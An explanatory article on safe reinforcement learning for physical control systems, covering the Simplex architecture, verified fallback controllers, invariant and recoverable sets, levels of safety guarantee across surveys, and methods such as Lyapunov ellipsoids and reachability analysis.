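# Safe reinforcement learning for physical control systems and the use of verified fallback controllers

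## Learned controllers and the idea of a fallback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers for cyber-physical systems, which are machines and plants whose physical behaviour is controlled by software through sensors and actuators. Examples include aircraft, walking robots, cars and industrial processes. In safe reinforcement learning, the controller must also respect safety constraints during training, in operation or both. One common approach relies little on the learned controller for safety and keeps a simpler controller ready to take over. Engineers verify the simpler controller by proving that it meets a stated property in every case that a stated model allows.

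### How a controller learns

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a controller as a function that maps the current state of a system to a control input, and treats "feedback controller" and "policy" as synonyms. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. Reinforcement learning researchers call the control input an action.

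Consider a car that drives straight at a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that can slow it at up to 5 m/s². Its state is its distance to the wall and its speed. An action is an acceleration, positive or negative, and a policy is any rule that gives one action for each state.

After each action, the controller receives the new state and a reward, a number computed by a formula the designers choose. For the car, they might subtract one point for every second the trip takes and a thousand points for a collision. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the objective as a policy that maximises the expected return. The return is the sum of all later rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. "Expected" means averaged over any randomness in the system or the policy.

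A Markov decision process describes this setup mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The car's state must therefore include its speed, since distance alone would not determine where the car will be a moment later. Real sensors seldom measure the full state. Phan and colleagues note that software can usually reconstruct it from recent measurements and actions, but that the reconstruction is error-prone.

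The policy is now usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The algorithm runs the policy, estimates which actions led to higher returns in which states, shifts the weights to make those actions more likely, and repeats. This can take many repetitions. Phan and colleagues used a million time steps, in runs of at most 500, to train a controller for an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if the controller keeps correcting it.

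Methods that do this without a model of the physics are called "model-free". The designer needs to supply little beyond the reward and the definitions of state and action, but the methods need data, which must come from a simulator, the machine itself or a fixed set of old recordings. "Model-based" methods also learn a model of how the system moves and train partly on its predictions. Schoellig and colleagues report that these methods typically need fewer samples.

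### Why the result is hard to prove safe

A policy can have a high expected return and still be unsafe. Suppose one policy for the car never crashes, while another brakes later, saves two seconds on every trip and crashes once in a thousand trips. Under the scoring above, and ignoring discounting, late braking gains two points per trip from the time saved and loses an average of one to crashes, so training favours it. A larger collision penalty would reverse the order here, but training would still favour late braking if crashes were rare enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, observe that safety terms in a reward are difficult to weight properly, can harm performance in unintended ways, and provide no guarantees once the machine is operating.

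It is hard to prove that a trained network will never crash the machine it controls. Even the small pendulum network that Phan and colleagues trained, with two hidden layers of 32 units, has over a thousand weights between those layers alone, and no single weight has a meaning that an engineer could check against a requirement. The proof would have to cover every state the machine might reach, and each command changes which states come next. Good behaviour in training is not sufficient evidence, because in a large state space the machine may later reach regions that training never visited. Tools can prove properties of particular networks, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of these controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees. Four years later, Schoellig and colleagues still list "none intrinsic" as the closed-loop guarantee that model-free reinforcement learning provides.

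Testing can expose a bad policy quickly, but it cannot on its own show that a policy meets the safety requirements of the most strictly regulated domains. In commercial aviation, the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft flying without pause would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

Training can also be dangerous. To learn which actions are good, an algorithm must have the policy try actions whose results it does not yet predict well. Researchers call this exploration, and often add random noise to the commands to widen the search. Exploration is harmless in a board game, but a wrong command to a machine may damage the machine or its surroundings, or injure people. With the reward above, the algorithm has no data showing that a collision is bad until one has happened. A simulator can be restarted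 after a collision, whereas a real car may be wrecked, so most training takes place in simulation. The result then depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the machine, including near the limits of its behaviour, where accidents happen.

### The origin of the fallback in Simplex

The idea of guarding an untrusted controller with a trusted one is older than deep learning and comes from a worry about replacing old software. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute were working on this problem for factories and defence systems. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who had written the control code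 had left, and the last attempt to change that code had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars.

The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha and colleagues objected that the copies share design errors and that voting leads to what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority still running the old program outvotes them, but if they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the whole system fails.

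Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, drops the requirement that the redundant programs agree. Two controllers may send quite different commands as long as both satisfy the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive but differ in comfort. A complex new controller can then run the plant under the supervision of a safety controller that engineers already trust. To protect this supervision, the architecture routes all communication between the new software and the rest of the system through the safety unit. The safety unit can also have higher priority on the processor, so that a new program stuck in a loop cannot take the computing time the safety unit needs.

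In a demonstration, the group used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited members of the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, inserting any bugs they liked. By the group's account, the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. This is good evidence about software errors, the only kind of fault the audience could introduce. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation written under Sha, points out that the pendulum would have had no defence against a faulty sensor.

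Later applications involved heavier equipment. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors. Crenshaw lists an F-16 controller and a model submarine among the prototypes. Sha (2001) gave the approach its motto, "using simplicity to control complexity", and questioned the common belief that software diversity makes a system robust.

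Simplex does not depend on how the complex controller was produced, so that controller can be a person or a neural network. The leading example in Hobbs and colleagues is an F-16 system that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Phan and colleagues used a learned policy as the complex controller and tested the arrangement on a simulated ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The learned policy acts as long as the simpler controller could still keep the system safe, and the simpler controller takes over before that stops being true.

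Several fields invented this arrangement independently, so its parts have many names. Hobbs and colleagues collected a long list of them, and the table shows the most common ones along with the names used by Crenshaw and by Phan and colleagues.

| Part | Role | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Pursues the task, without a proof of safety | Primary, advanced, nominal, complex, unverified or high-performance controller |
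| Fallback controller | Keeps the system safe, often with modest performance | Backup, recovery, reversionary, safety, verified or high-assurance controller |
| Safety filter | Checks each command and passes, changes or replaces it | Run time assurance mechanism, decision module, decision machine, shield |
| Whole arrangement | Combines the three | Simplex architecture, run time assurance, safety filtering, shielded learning, sandboxing |

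The term "baseline controller" is ambiguous in this literature. Phan and colleagues use it for the verified fallback, but Hobbs and colleagues found that others also use it for the unverified controller. Some of the other terms differ in meaning. A recovery controller handles the emergency and hands control back as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller takes over for the rest of the mission, at lower performance. "Simplex" usually implies a switch between two complete controllers. "Run time assurance", the aerospace term, also covers filters that adjust a command only as far as safety requires.

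### States from which a rescue is still possible

The car example shows exactly what it means to say that the fallback "could still rescue the system." The safety rule is that the distance to the wall, d, must never fall below zero. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. For the car, this means every state with d ≥ 0, whatever the speed.

If the car is 30 m from the wall and still travelling at 20 m/s, it can no longer avoid hitting it, even though it has not yet broken any rule. Full braking at 5 m/s² takes four seconds to stop the car, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it needs 40 m. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration, which here gives 400/10. Even if the driver brakes fully from this instant, the car reaches the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

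The safe set excludes such states and contains those from which some allowed control keeps the system in the constraint set from then on. For a car moving towards the wall, these are the states with d ≥ v²/(2b). The boundary is at 40 m for a speed of 20 m/s and at 10 m for 10 m/s, because halving the speed divides the stopping distance by four. Hobbs and colleagues work out the same boundary for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle, and they call the states in the constraint set but outside the safe set inevitable collision states. Crenshaw had earlier used the example of a car 3 m from a wall and moving at 3 m/s to make the point that a car that is not colliding now may still collide within the next second.

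The 1995 report on Simplex used a cruder measure, defining the safety margin as the shortest distance from the states of normal operation to those that cause damage. This distance alone is not enough to determine whether the fallback controller can act in time to prevent damage.

A set is invariant under a controller if the system, once inside the set, never leaves it while that controller acts. The car's safe set is invariant under full braking. The proof uses the spare distance, d − v²/(2b). While the car brakes, d shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate (v/b) × b, which is also v. The spare distance therefore stays constant until the car stops, so if it is zero or more at the start, d never falls below zero. For example, a car that starts braking 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s stops 10 m short of it. The larger constraint set is not invariant under any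 controller the car could have, as the state at 30 m shows.

Whether a set is invariant depends on both the system and its controller. If full braking is replaced by a gentler fallback that slows the car by 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s doubles to 80 m. At that speed, states between 40 m and 80 m are still in the safe set because harder braking would stop the car in time, but the gentler fallback would not. Phan and colleagues therefore define each fallback's recoverable region as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves under that fallback's commands. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) use the same term for the states that verification of the fallback has proved safe.

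For the car, full braking makes the recoverable region as large as the safe set, but this is rarely possible for more complicated machines. Methods for computing invariant sets scale badly with the number of state variables, and the sets they produce may be much smaller than the largest possible. A small set reduces performance because the fallback has to take over in many states where the learned policy could have continued safely.

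### A guarantee without a proof about the policy

An invariant set allows a short proof that the combined system is safe. The system starts in the recoverable region of the fallback. Before each command takes effect, the filter uses a model to check whether the command would keep the system in that region until the next check. If it would, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it has been proven to keep the system in the region. The system is therefore still in the region at the next check, where the same reasoning applies. Because the region lies inside the constraint set, the system never breaks a safety rule.

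The argument does not depend on how the learned policy works or how well it was trained. It would hold even if the policy chose actions at random, although the car would then spend most of its time braking. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after retraining. The filter can also protect the system while the policy is still learning, which addresses the danger of exploration on real hardware.

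The argument does depend on the model. It assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², that the sensors report distance and speed correctly, that the check finishes in time, and that the software of the filter and the fallback does what the proof describes. Some proofs allow reality to differ from the model by up to a stated amount, the disturbance bound, but that bound is also an assumption. On a wet road that halves the braking force, a car 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s counts as safe in the proof but hits the wall at about 12 m/s. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha raise this problem for Simplex itself, because a physical failure can change how the system moves, and a design made for the intact machine may not work for the damaged one.

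The guarantee also does not cover how well the system performs its task. Whether the car arrives, and how often the fallback interrupts it, depends on the learned policy, and the evidence for that policy comes from measurements in simulation and on test runs. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want some confidence in the policy too, rather than relying on the filter alone. They also advise against adding a monitor and a second controller wherever a simple controller could meet the requirements alone, because the additions bring cost, more components that can fail and openings for an attacker.

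## Choosing what kind of guarantee to aim for

The safety proof for the car required knowing, before any learning began, how braking changes distance and speed and how hard the brakes can slow the car. In many projects, engineers start with less. They may have a model but no reliable limit on its error, an old controller that has run for years without a safety proof, or only recordings of the machine at work. What they know at the start limits the guarantees they can later give. Five surveys published between 2015 and 2026 are relevant to choosing a guarantee, and each divides the field differently.

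### How the surveys divide the field

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted methods by the part of the learning process they change. Some methods change the objective. Instead of simply maximizing expected return, they can maximize the worst-case return, subtract a penalty for risk, or limit some other expected quantity. The survey repeats an example by Heger in which policy A has an expected return of 311 and policy B has one of 310 (omitting a small term they share). A's worst-case return is 44 and B's is still 310, so a worst-case objective selects B although A is slightly better on average.

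Other methods keep the objective and change how the policy explores. They give the algorithm initial knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or use a measure of risk to steer it away from dangerous actions. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert at the task. It resembles a fallback controller, but it guides learning, and García and Fernández do not require any proof about its behavior.

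Their division helps someone designing an algorithm, but it does not separate methods with a proof from those without one. For instance, a worst-case objective selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, but that outcome may still be a crash.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods into three families by the strength of the guarantee and by how much the designer must know. Methods from control theory start with a model and learn the part of the physics it leaves out, usually with a probabilistic or hard guarantee. Reinforcement learning methods that start without a model mostly just encourage safe behaviour. The third family, which includes verified fallbacks, takes a controller learned without regard to safety and makes it safe from outside, by constraining it, correcting its commands or keeping a backup controller ready. These methods also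 typically reach a probabilistic or hard guarantee.

Later surveys have a narrower scope. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) considers only hard guarantees and groups methods by whether the system replaces an unsafe command, shifts it to the nearest safe one, or prevents the policy from choosing it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) groups methods by the mathematical tool used in the proof. A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy. If it keeps falling, the system settles at a desired state. A barrier function marks the edge of a safe set, and a condition on its rate of change keeps the system inside.

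The 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues is the most useful of the five for an engineer choosing a guarantee to aim for. Its main table lists, for each family of methods, what the designer must know, how the method accounts for errors in what it learns, and which guarantee it can provide.

### Three levels of guarantee

Brunke and colleagues write a safety rule as a quantity c that must not exceed zero. For the car, c is −d, where d is the distance to the wall. They define three levels by how firmly the designer can promise that c ≤ 0. Krasowski and colleagues call the same three levels soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

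With soft constraints, the designer builds safety into the objective. One way is to allow c to rise to some ε above zero and add a penalty that grows with ε. Another is to limit the expected total safety cost of a run, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process. Neither requires a model, because the algorithm learns from experience which actions incur these penalties or costs. Krasowski and colleagues see this as the main advantage of soft constraints and recommend them where unsafe actions do no major damage.

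Soft constraints do not protect the machine during training. The policy may try any action, and violations are most likely early on. Violations can also occur in operation even when the method works as intended. If an engineer allows one collision per thousand trips, the late-braking policy described earlier meets that limit because it crashes exactly that often.

Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex optimisation, where every local optimum is also the best overall, a soft constraint with a large enough penalty gives the same answer as a hard constraint whenever the constraint can be met. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a large penalty on collisions does not give the same assurance.

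A probabilistic guarantee states that c ≤ 0 holds with probability at least p. To derive it, engineers need either a probability distribution for the disturbances or a statistical model of the machine whose margins of error they have reason to trust. Many methods use a Gaussian process, which fits a function to data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Krasowski and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees especially suitable when engineers cannot firmly bound modelling errors, measurement errors or disturbances.

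A guarantee of safety with probability p can cover training. Several methods start in a small region the designer believes is safe and enlarge it as data arrive. Some unsafe actions will still occur, so one violation is weak evidence that the guarantee was wrong. A violation rate well above 1 − p means the assumed distribution or the statistical model is wrong.

Engineers should check what the stated probability applies to. Brunke and colleagues define p separately for each constraint and each time step. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so p = 0.999 allows a constraint to be violated at an average of 36 steps every hour. Keeping the probability of violation at each step below one in 36 million is enough to keep the chance of any violation in that hour below one in a thousand. The true probability of satisfying the constraint may also be lower than the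 stated p. Brunke and colleagues report that controllers based on Gaussian processes usually need approximations to run in real time, and that these can violate the probabilistic constraint.

Under a hard guarantee, c ≤ 0 holds at every step, for every disturbance within the bound. The model used in the proof may be much simpler than the machine, but it must cover everything the machine can do that matters for safety. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. The system must also start in a state where the proof applies, and its sensors must measure the state to within a known error. If the safety filter is in place between the policy and the machine from the first training step, the guarantee covers training as well as operation.

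At this level, a single violation means that an assumption was false or that someone made a mistake in the proof or the code, and engineers should find out which before they run the machine again. The exception is an unsafe event that the specification excludes. Krasowski and colleagues point out that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others. For example, a car with such a hard guarantee can still be hit from behind.

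In the car example, a stronger guarantee also reduces performance because the car must brake earlier. Suppose engineers can establish that its brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the fallback must start braking 50 m from the wall to give a hard guarantee. If they know only that 99.9% of stops achieve at least 4.5 m/s², braking from about 44 m gives a probabilistic guarantee of 99.9% per stop. If they describe the deceleration by a normal distribution, no distance gives a hard guarantee, because the distribution assigns some probability to the brakes not working at all. They would first have to show that such weak braking cannot occur.

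A project can choose different levels of guarantee for different constraints. Brunke and colleagues observe that designers often treat limits on the commands as hard and limits on the state as soft. For the car, the distance to the wall could have a hard guarantee while passenger comfort remains a soft constraint.

### How much research reaches the hard level

Krasowski and colleagues searched two databases for papers on safe, verified, formal or shielded reinforcement learning and found 620 after removing duplicates. They judged 160 relevant from their titles and abstracts. After reading those closely, they accepted 47 as provably safe reinforcement learning, about 8% of the 620. They excluded work that only verifies a policy after training, so the 47 papers don't cover every proof in the field.

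Some of the 47 methods have no hard guarantee as published. Several assume unbounded disturbances, and Krasowski and colleagues included them because they would be provably safe if the disturbances were bounded. One example is a filter by Wabersich and Zeilinger, which models the physics with a Gaussian process. An engineer who picks a method from the list must therefore check whether it assumes a bound or whether one still has to be found.

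At most six of the 47 papers report physical experiments, one of them with a small-scale racing car. Physical experiments matter because the programmer of a simulator chooses how large the disturbances are, so the disturbance bound holds by construction. Krasowski and colleagues did this when they compared methods on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. A simulation without violations is evidence that the proof and the code are correct, but it cannot show that the bound holds for a real machine.

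Brunke and colleagues found a similar pattern in their wider review. Of the three families of methods, those that enforce safety from outside the learned controller had the largest share of real-world experiments, but even their experiments were mostly simulated.

### Where model-free learning gets its guarantees

The table by Schoellig and colleagues lists the guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic." According to the same row, the method does not explicitly model the errors in what it learns, which helps explain the lack of an intrinsic guarantee. A proof needs either a bound on those errors or a distribution for them, and model-free learning provides neither.

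Kushwaha and Biron's survey is compatible with the tutorial, although the two appear to disagree. Kushwaha and Biron report that model-based methods mostly give strict guarantees, while model-free methods give probabilistic or confidence bounds. One of their examples of successful model-free learning is a controller by Cheng and colleagues, tested on a simulated pendulum and on simulated cars following one another. It combines a model-free learning algorithm with a barrier function that relies on a model. "Model-free" describes how the policy learns, and the guarantee comes from the barrier function's model. The word "intrinsic" in the tutorial's entry is therefore important, because this guarantee comes from outside the learning algorithm.

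The same is true of much model-based reinforcement learning, where learning a model does not by itself make the policy safe. In the tutorial's table, these methods get their safety from Lyapunov functions, barrier functions, safety filters or soft constraints that the designer adds. Anyone judging a claim of safe learning needs to find the component the proof relies on and check what its designers assumed about the machine.

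### Words that change meaning between surveys

García and Fernández call learning safe if it aims for "reasonable system performance", respects safety constraints, or both, so a method that only makes returns less variable can count as safe. Kushwaha and Biron call a system safe if it never enters an unsafe set. They extend the idea to stability, which means roughly that the system stays near a desired state or returns to it. Schoellig and colleagues treat stability and safety as separate properties.

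A controller that always brings a chemical reactor back to its target temperature is stable, but the temperature may exceed the safe limit on the way. Brunke and colleagues count stability among their safety constraints, so a method can reach their probabilistic or hard level by guaranteeing stability alone. They say some of these methods cannot account for limits on the state or the commands. An engineer who needs to keep a car away from a wall must therefore check which property the guarantee covers as well as its level.

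"Safe state" is also ambiguous. Krasowski and colleagues use it for any state in the constraint set, meaning one that meets all safety specifications at that moment, so the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is in a safe state even though it is certain to crash. They call a state "provably safe" if a verified safe action exists from it. Sign conventions for barrier functions also differ. Kushwaha and Biron define the safe side as the states where the function is zero or negative, whereas Brunke and colleagues and Schoellig and colleagues define it as those where it is zero or positive. Someone who copies a formula from one survey into a design based on another could end up treating unsafe states as safe.

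Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it gives hard guarantees during both training and operation. A policy that crashes repeatedly in a simulator and then flies a real aircraft behind a proven filter would not qualify, although the filter protects the aircraft just as well. They do not apply this rule consistently, since their list includes a method by Bastani that adds its safety check only after training. Brunke and colleagues use the phrase more loosely. They credit one method with "provably safe policy improvement" even though it relies on a learned estimate of danger, which they say supports only soft constraints.

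The two surveys also disagree about the level of some methods. Recovery RL trains one network to estimate the risk of an action and another to supply a replacement when the risk is too high. Krasowski and colleagues list it under probabilistic guarantees, while Brunke and colleagues place it at the lower, soft level. The lower rating is more defensible because, without a limit on the error of the network's estimate, an action with an estimated 1% risk of failure could have a much higher true risk.

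"Certified" can mislead people who work in regulated industries. In aviation, certification is a regulator's approval, but Brunke and colleagues use the word for mathematical assurance, which may be hard or only probabilistic, that a learned controller meets a constraint or remains stable. They also warn that errors in a learned model can lead a filter to apply "falsely certified" commands, which pass the check but are unsafe.

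A "certificate" is usually the Lyapunov or barrier function itself. Kushwaha and Biron describe methods that train a neural network to serve as a Lyapunov function by reducing its average violation of the required conditions over a sample of states. A low average does not prove that the conditions hold at the states between those sampled. Other methods in their review formally verify the function after training, and only this verification proves that it meets the conditions.

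### Matching the guarantee to the available knowledge

Engineers usually get a hard guarantee by combining a model of the machine with a disturbance bound, which is a limit on how far the real machine can differ from the model. With the model alone, they can prove that the fallback is safe in the model, but not that it is safe on the machine. Krasowski and colleagues recommend conformance checking, which tests whether the model covers the behaviour in recordings of the real machine. The resulting bound depends on the recordings, so they should include the worst conditions the machine will meet.

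Even without a proof, engineers can use an existing controller to collect data at low risk and as a starting point for learning. But its service record only measures past performance, and without a model they cannot calculate the states from which it could rescue the system. Brunke and colleagues and Kushwaha and Biron both describe a method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that starts with a safe controller, a partial model, a Lyapunov function and known limits on how sharply the physics can change from one state to the next. The method uses a Gaussian process to learn the rest, and gives a probabilistic guarantee of stability in a region that grows as the data accumulate.

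Data alone can support a strong guarantee if engineers know that the system is linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its current state and commands. Schoellig and colleagues describe a method that computes a stabilising controller from recordings of such a system, without a model. The recordings must be varied enough that the matrix of recorded commands and states has a rank equal to the number of commands plus the number of state variables. The car has one command and two state variables, so the rank must be three, which takes at least three suitably different samples. If the data are noisy, engineers also need a bound on the noise. Enforcing a distance limit takes a further step, such as using a predictive controller that plans ahead with the same data. If engineers don't know that the system is linear, recordings support only soft constraints.

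The table combines these results. It gives the strongest guarantee that the available knowledge can support, assuming that the necessary computations are feasible.

| What the engineers have | Strongest guarantee for the machine | What they still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model, disturbance bound and existing controller | Hard, in training and operation | Prove the controller safe in the model and find the states from which it can rescue the system |
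| Model and disturbance bound, but no controller | Hard, in training and operation | Design a fallback, then prove it safe |
| Model and a probability distribution for disturbances | Probabilistic | Check whether the probability applies to a step, a run or a lifetime |
| Model with unknown error | Soft; any hard guarantee applies only to the model | Test the machine to establish a disturbance bound or distribution |
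| Partial model, safe existing controller and limits on how sharply the physics can change | Probabilistic | Find a Lyapunov function, start in a known safe region and enlarge it with data |
| Existing controller only | Soft; its service record is evidence but not proof | Use it to collect data for a model |
| Data from a system known to be linear, with a noise bound | Hard | Check that the data are varied enough and that the system stays linear wherever it will operate |
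| Data only | Soft | Build a model, or restrict the policy to uses where a violation does little harm |

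## Building a fallback controller and proving it safe

Engineers can build a verified fallback in four steps. They write the hazard as inequalities, fix a model of the system and a bound on the disturbances, design a simple controller, and compute a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller. With a single state variable, the four steps take only a few lines of arithmetic.

### The four steps on a one-variable system

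Hobbs and colleagues write each safety rule as a function of the state, and the function's value must never be negative. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 m apart, the function is their distance in metres minus 30. If x is a machine's deviation from its target, such as a reactor's temperature error, and damage occurs once x exceeds 10 in either direction, the rules are 10 − x ≥ 0 and 10 + x ≥ 0.

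The model is x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where x is the current deviation and x⁺ is the deviation one time step later. Without control, the deviation grows by 20% per step. The command u must stay between −1 and 1. The disturbance w stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and represents everything the model leaves out, including errors in its coefficients. If the true growth factor were 1.21, for example, the error at x = 4.5 would be 0.045, almost half of the bound on w.

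The fallback applies u = −1.2x, which would cancel the deviation in one step, and uses the full command of −1 or +1 when that formula exceeds the limit. We look for an interval |x| ≤ c that the system never leaves under this controller. At the upper edge, the fallback applies −1 and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the next deviation is at most 1.2c − 1 + 0.1. This must not exceed c, so the largest possible c is 4.5. From every other state in that interval, the next deviation is also at most 4.5, and by symmetry it is at least −4.5.

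Outside the interval, no controller with this command limit can guarantee safety. If x is 4.6 and the disturbance stays at its worst, the excess over 4.5 grows by 20% per step even at full command. x stays within the safety limit of 10 for 21 steps and exceeds it on the 22nd.

Doubling the disturbance bound to 0.2 shrinks the interval to |x| ≤ 4. In general, c = (command limit − disturbance bound) / 0.2, so raising the bound by 0.1 lowers c by 0.5, and a bound of 1 reduces c to zero. A more cautious bound therefore makes the fallback controller take over earlier.

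### Linear feedback and Lyapunov ellipsoids

With more variables, the simplest controller is linear feedback, in which the command is a weighted sum of the state variables. In the one-variable example, this means u = −kx, and the proof holds only for |x| ≤ 1/k because the command would exceed its limit beyond that range. The proof covers |x| up to 0.83 for a strong feedback of k = 1.2, and up to 3.33 for a gentler k = 0.3.

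The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity from earlier. If V falls along every trajectory, the system cannot leave a region of the form V ≤ c. For a quadratic V, this region is an ellipsoid. Hobbs and colleagues consider a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1, under the acceleration u = −x₁ − x₂. They use V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². As the mass moves, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, where the mass is at rest. The ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the allowed square and covers about 69% of it.

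Hobbs and colleagues limit the acceleration to a magnitude of 1 and state that the feedback respects this limit throughout the square. But at x₁ = x₂ = 0.6, which lies inside the ellipse, the formula gives an acceleration of −1.2. The calculation above therefore covers only the smaller ellipse V ≤ 0.62, where the command stays within the limit. Covering the larger ellipse requires repeating the calculation with the command cut off at ±1.

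*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) proves a general version that includes this check. The proof assumes that the machine has an equilibrium inside the constraint set, that holding it there takes less than the full command, and that linear feedback can stabilise the machine close to that equilibrium. The ellipsoid must be small enough that V still falls despite the error of the linear approximation, the ellipsoid lies within the constraint set, and the feedback stays within the command limits. The theorem shows that such an ellipsoid exists, but engineers still have to calculate its size. The theorem also assumes no disturbance. If there is one, V must fall fast enough at the ellipsoid's edge to outweigh the worst disturbance.

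For linear models, solving a convex optimisation problem called a linear matrix inequality gives both the feedback and the ellipsoid, even with many variables. This has made ellipsoids the standard choice. In *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019) reviewed Simplex systems designed to handle model errors, network delays and cyber attacks, and found that all relied on Lyapunov sets. But an ellipsoid may cover only a small part of the safe set, especially when the machine is strongly nonlinear.

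### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Working backwards gives the largest possible safe set. In the one-variable example, the calculation starts with the constraint set |x| ≤ 10 and removes every state from which the worst disturbance could push the system out in one step, whatever the command. That leaves |x| ≤ 9.08. Removing the states that could leave this smaller set lowers the bound to 8.32, and with further rounds it approaches 4.5. The intermediate sets are not invariant, so stopping early gives a set that could be mistaken for a safe one.

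Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does the same in continuous time for nonlinear models. It assigns each state a value equal to the smallest safety margin that will occur under the best control inputs and the worst disturbances. The states with a value of zero or more form the safe set, and the best control inputs define a fallback controller. A computer approximates the values by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states.

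The size of the grid limits the method. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per point, a table takes 400 megabytes for four variables, four terabytes for six, and 400 million terabytes for ten. This is still a practical barrier. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) left a Hamilton-Jacobi method out of its tests on a 12-variable quadrotor because the method does not scale to that many variables.

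A similar backward calculation gives a fallback with a probabilistic guarantee when the noise is unbounded. Zhong and colleagues divide the states and commands into a grid and compute, for each cell, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps. The fallback uses the command that achieves this probability. Since the probability rises with n, they choose the largest n that keeps it below a tolerated level from every cell. The guarantee covers only those n steps, whereas an invariant set protects the system indefinitely.

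### Set-based reachability

A computer can track a whole set of states at once instead of using a grid. This takes the least computation when the set is a zonotope, which contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, called generators, each scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. Under a linear model, the computer finds the next set by multiplying the centre and each generator by a matrix and adding new generators for the disturbance. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) compares the possible shapes. Zonotopes make invariant sets of high-dimensional systems efficient to compute, while general polytopes fit more closely and so give larger sets, but take more computation.

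For linear models, these methods handle far more variables than a grid can. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) computes a conservative version of the 20-step controllable set for a system with 100 state variables in under 15 seconds on a standard computer. The controllable set contains the states from which some controller can reach a target set in 20 steps without breaking a constraint, whatever the disturbance. If the target set is invariant, a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely from any of these states.

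Nonlinear machines and controllers that switch between modes are harder to prove safe. Maderbacher and colleagues compute the states the system can reach under the fallback, step by step, until each new set lies inside those already found. The union of these sets is then invariant, and if it contains no unsafe state, it becomes the fallback's recoverable region. The calculation may never finish, because each step slightly overestimates the reachable set and the errors can grow faster than the true set shrinks. Maderbacher and colleagues represent the sets as boxes, which overestimate more than other shapes but make it easy to check whether several old sets together cover a new one.

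### Growing and repairing the proved region

Because these errors tend to make the first recoverable region too small, Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge it while the system runs. When the advanced controller, in the role of the learned policy, proposes a command that would leave the region, their tool widens the resulting states into a larger box and calculates where the fallback would lead from there. If every path returns to the region or settles into a new invariant set without entering an unsafe state, the tool adds these states to the region and the command goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback acts. If the computer is too slow to finish this check within a control cycle, the fallback can act immediately and the tool can later add any states that pass.

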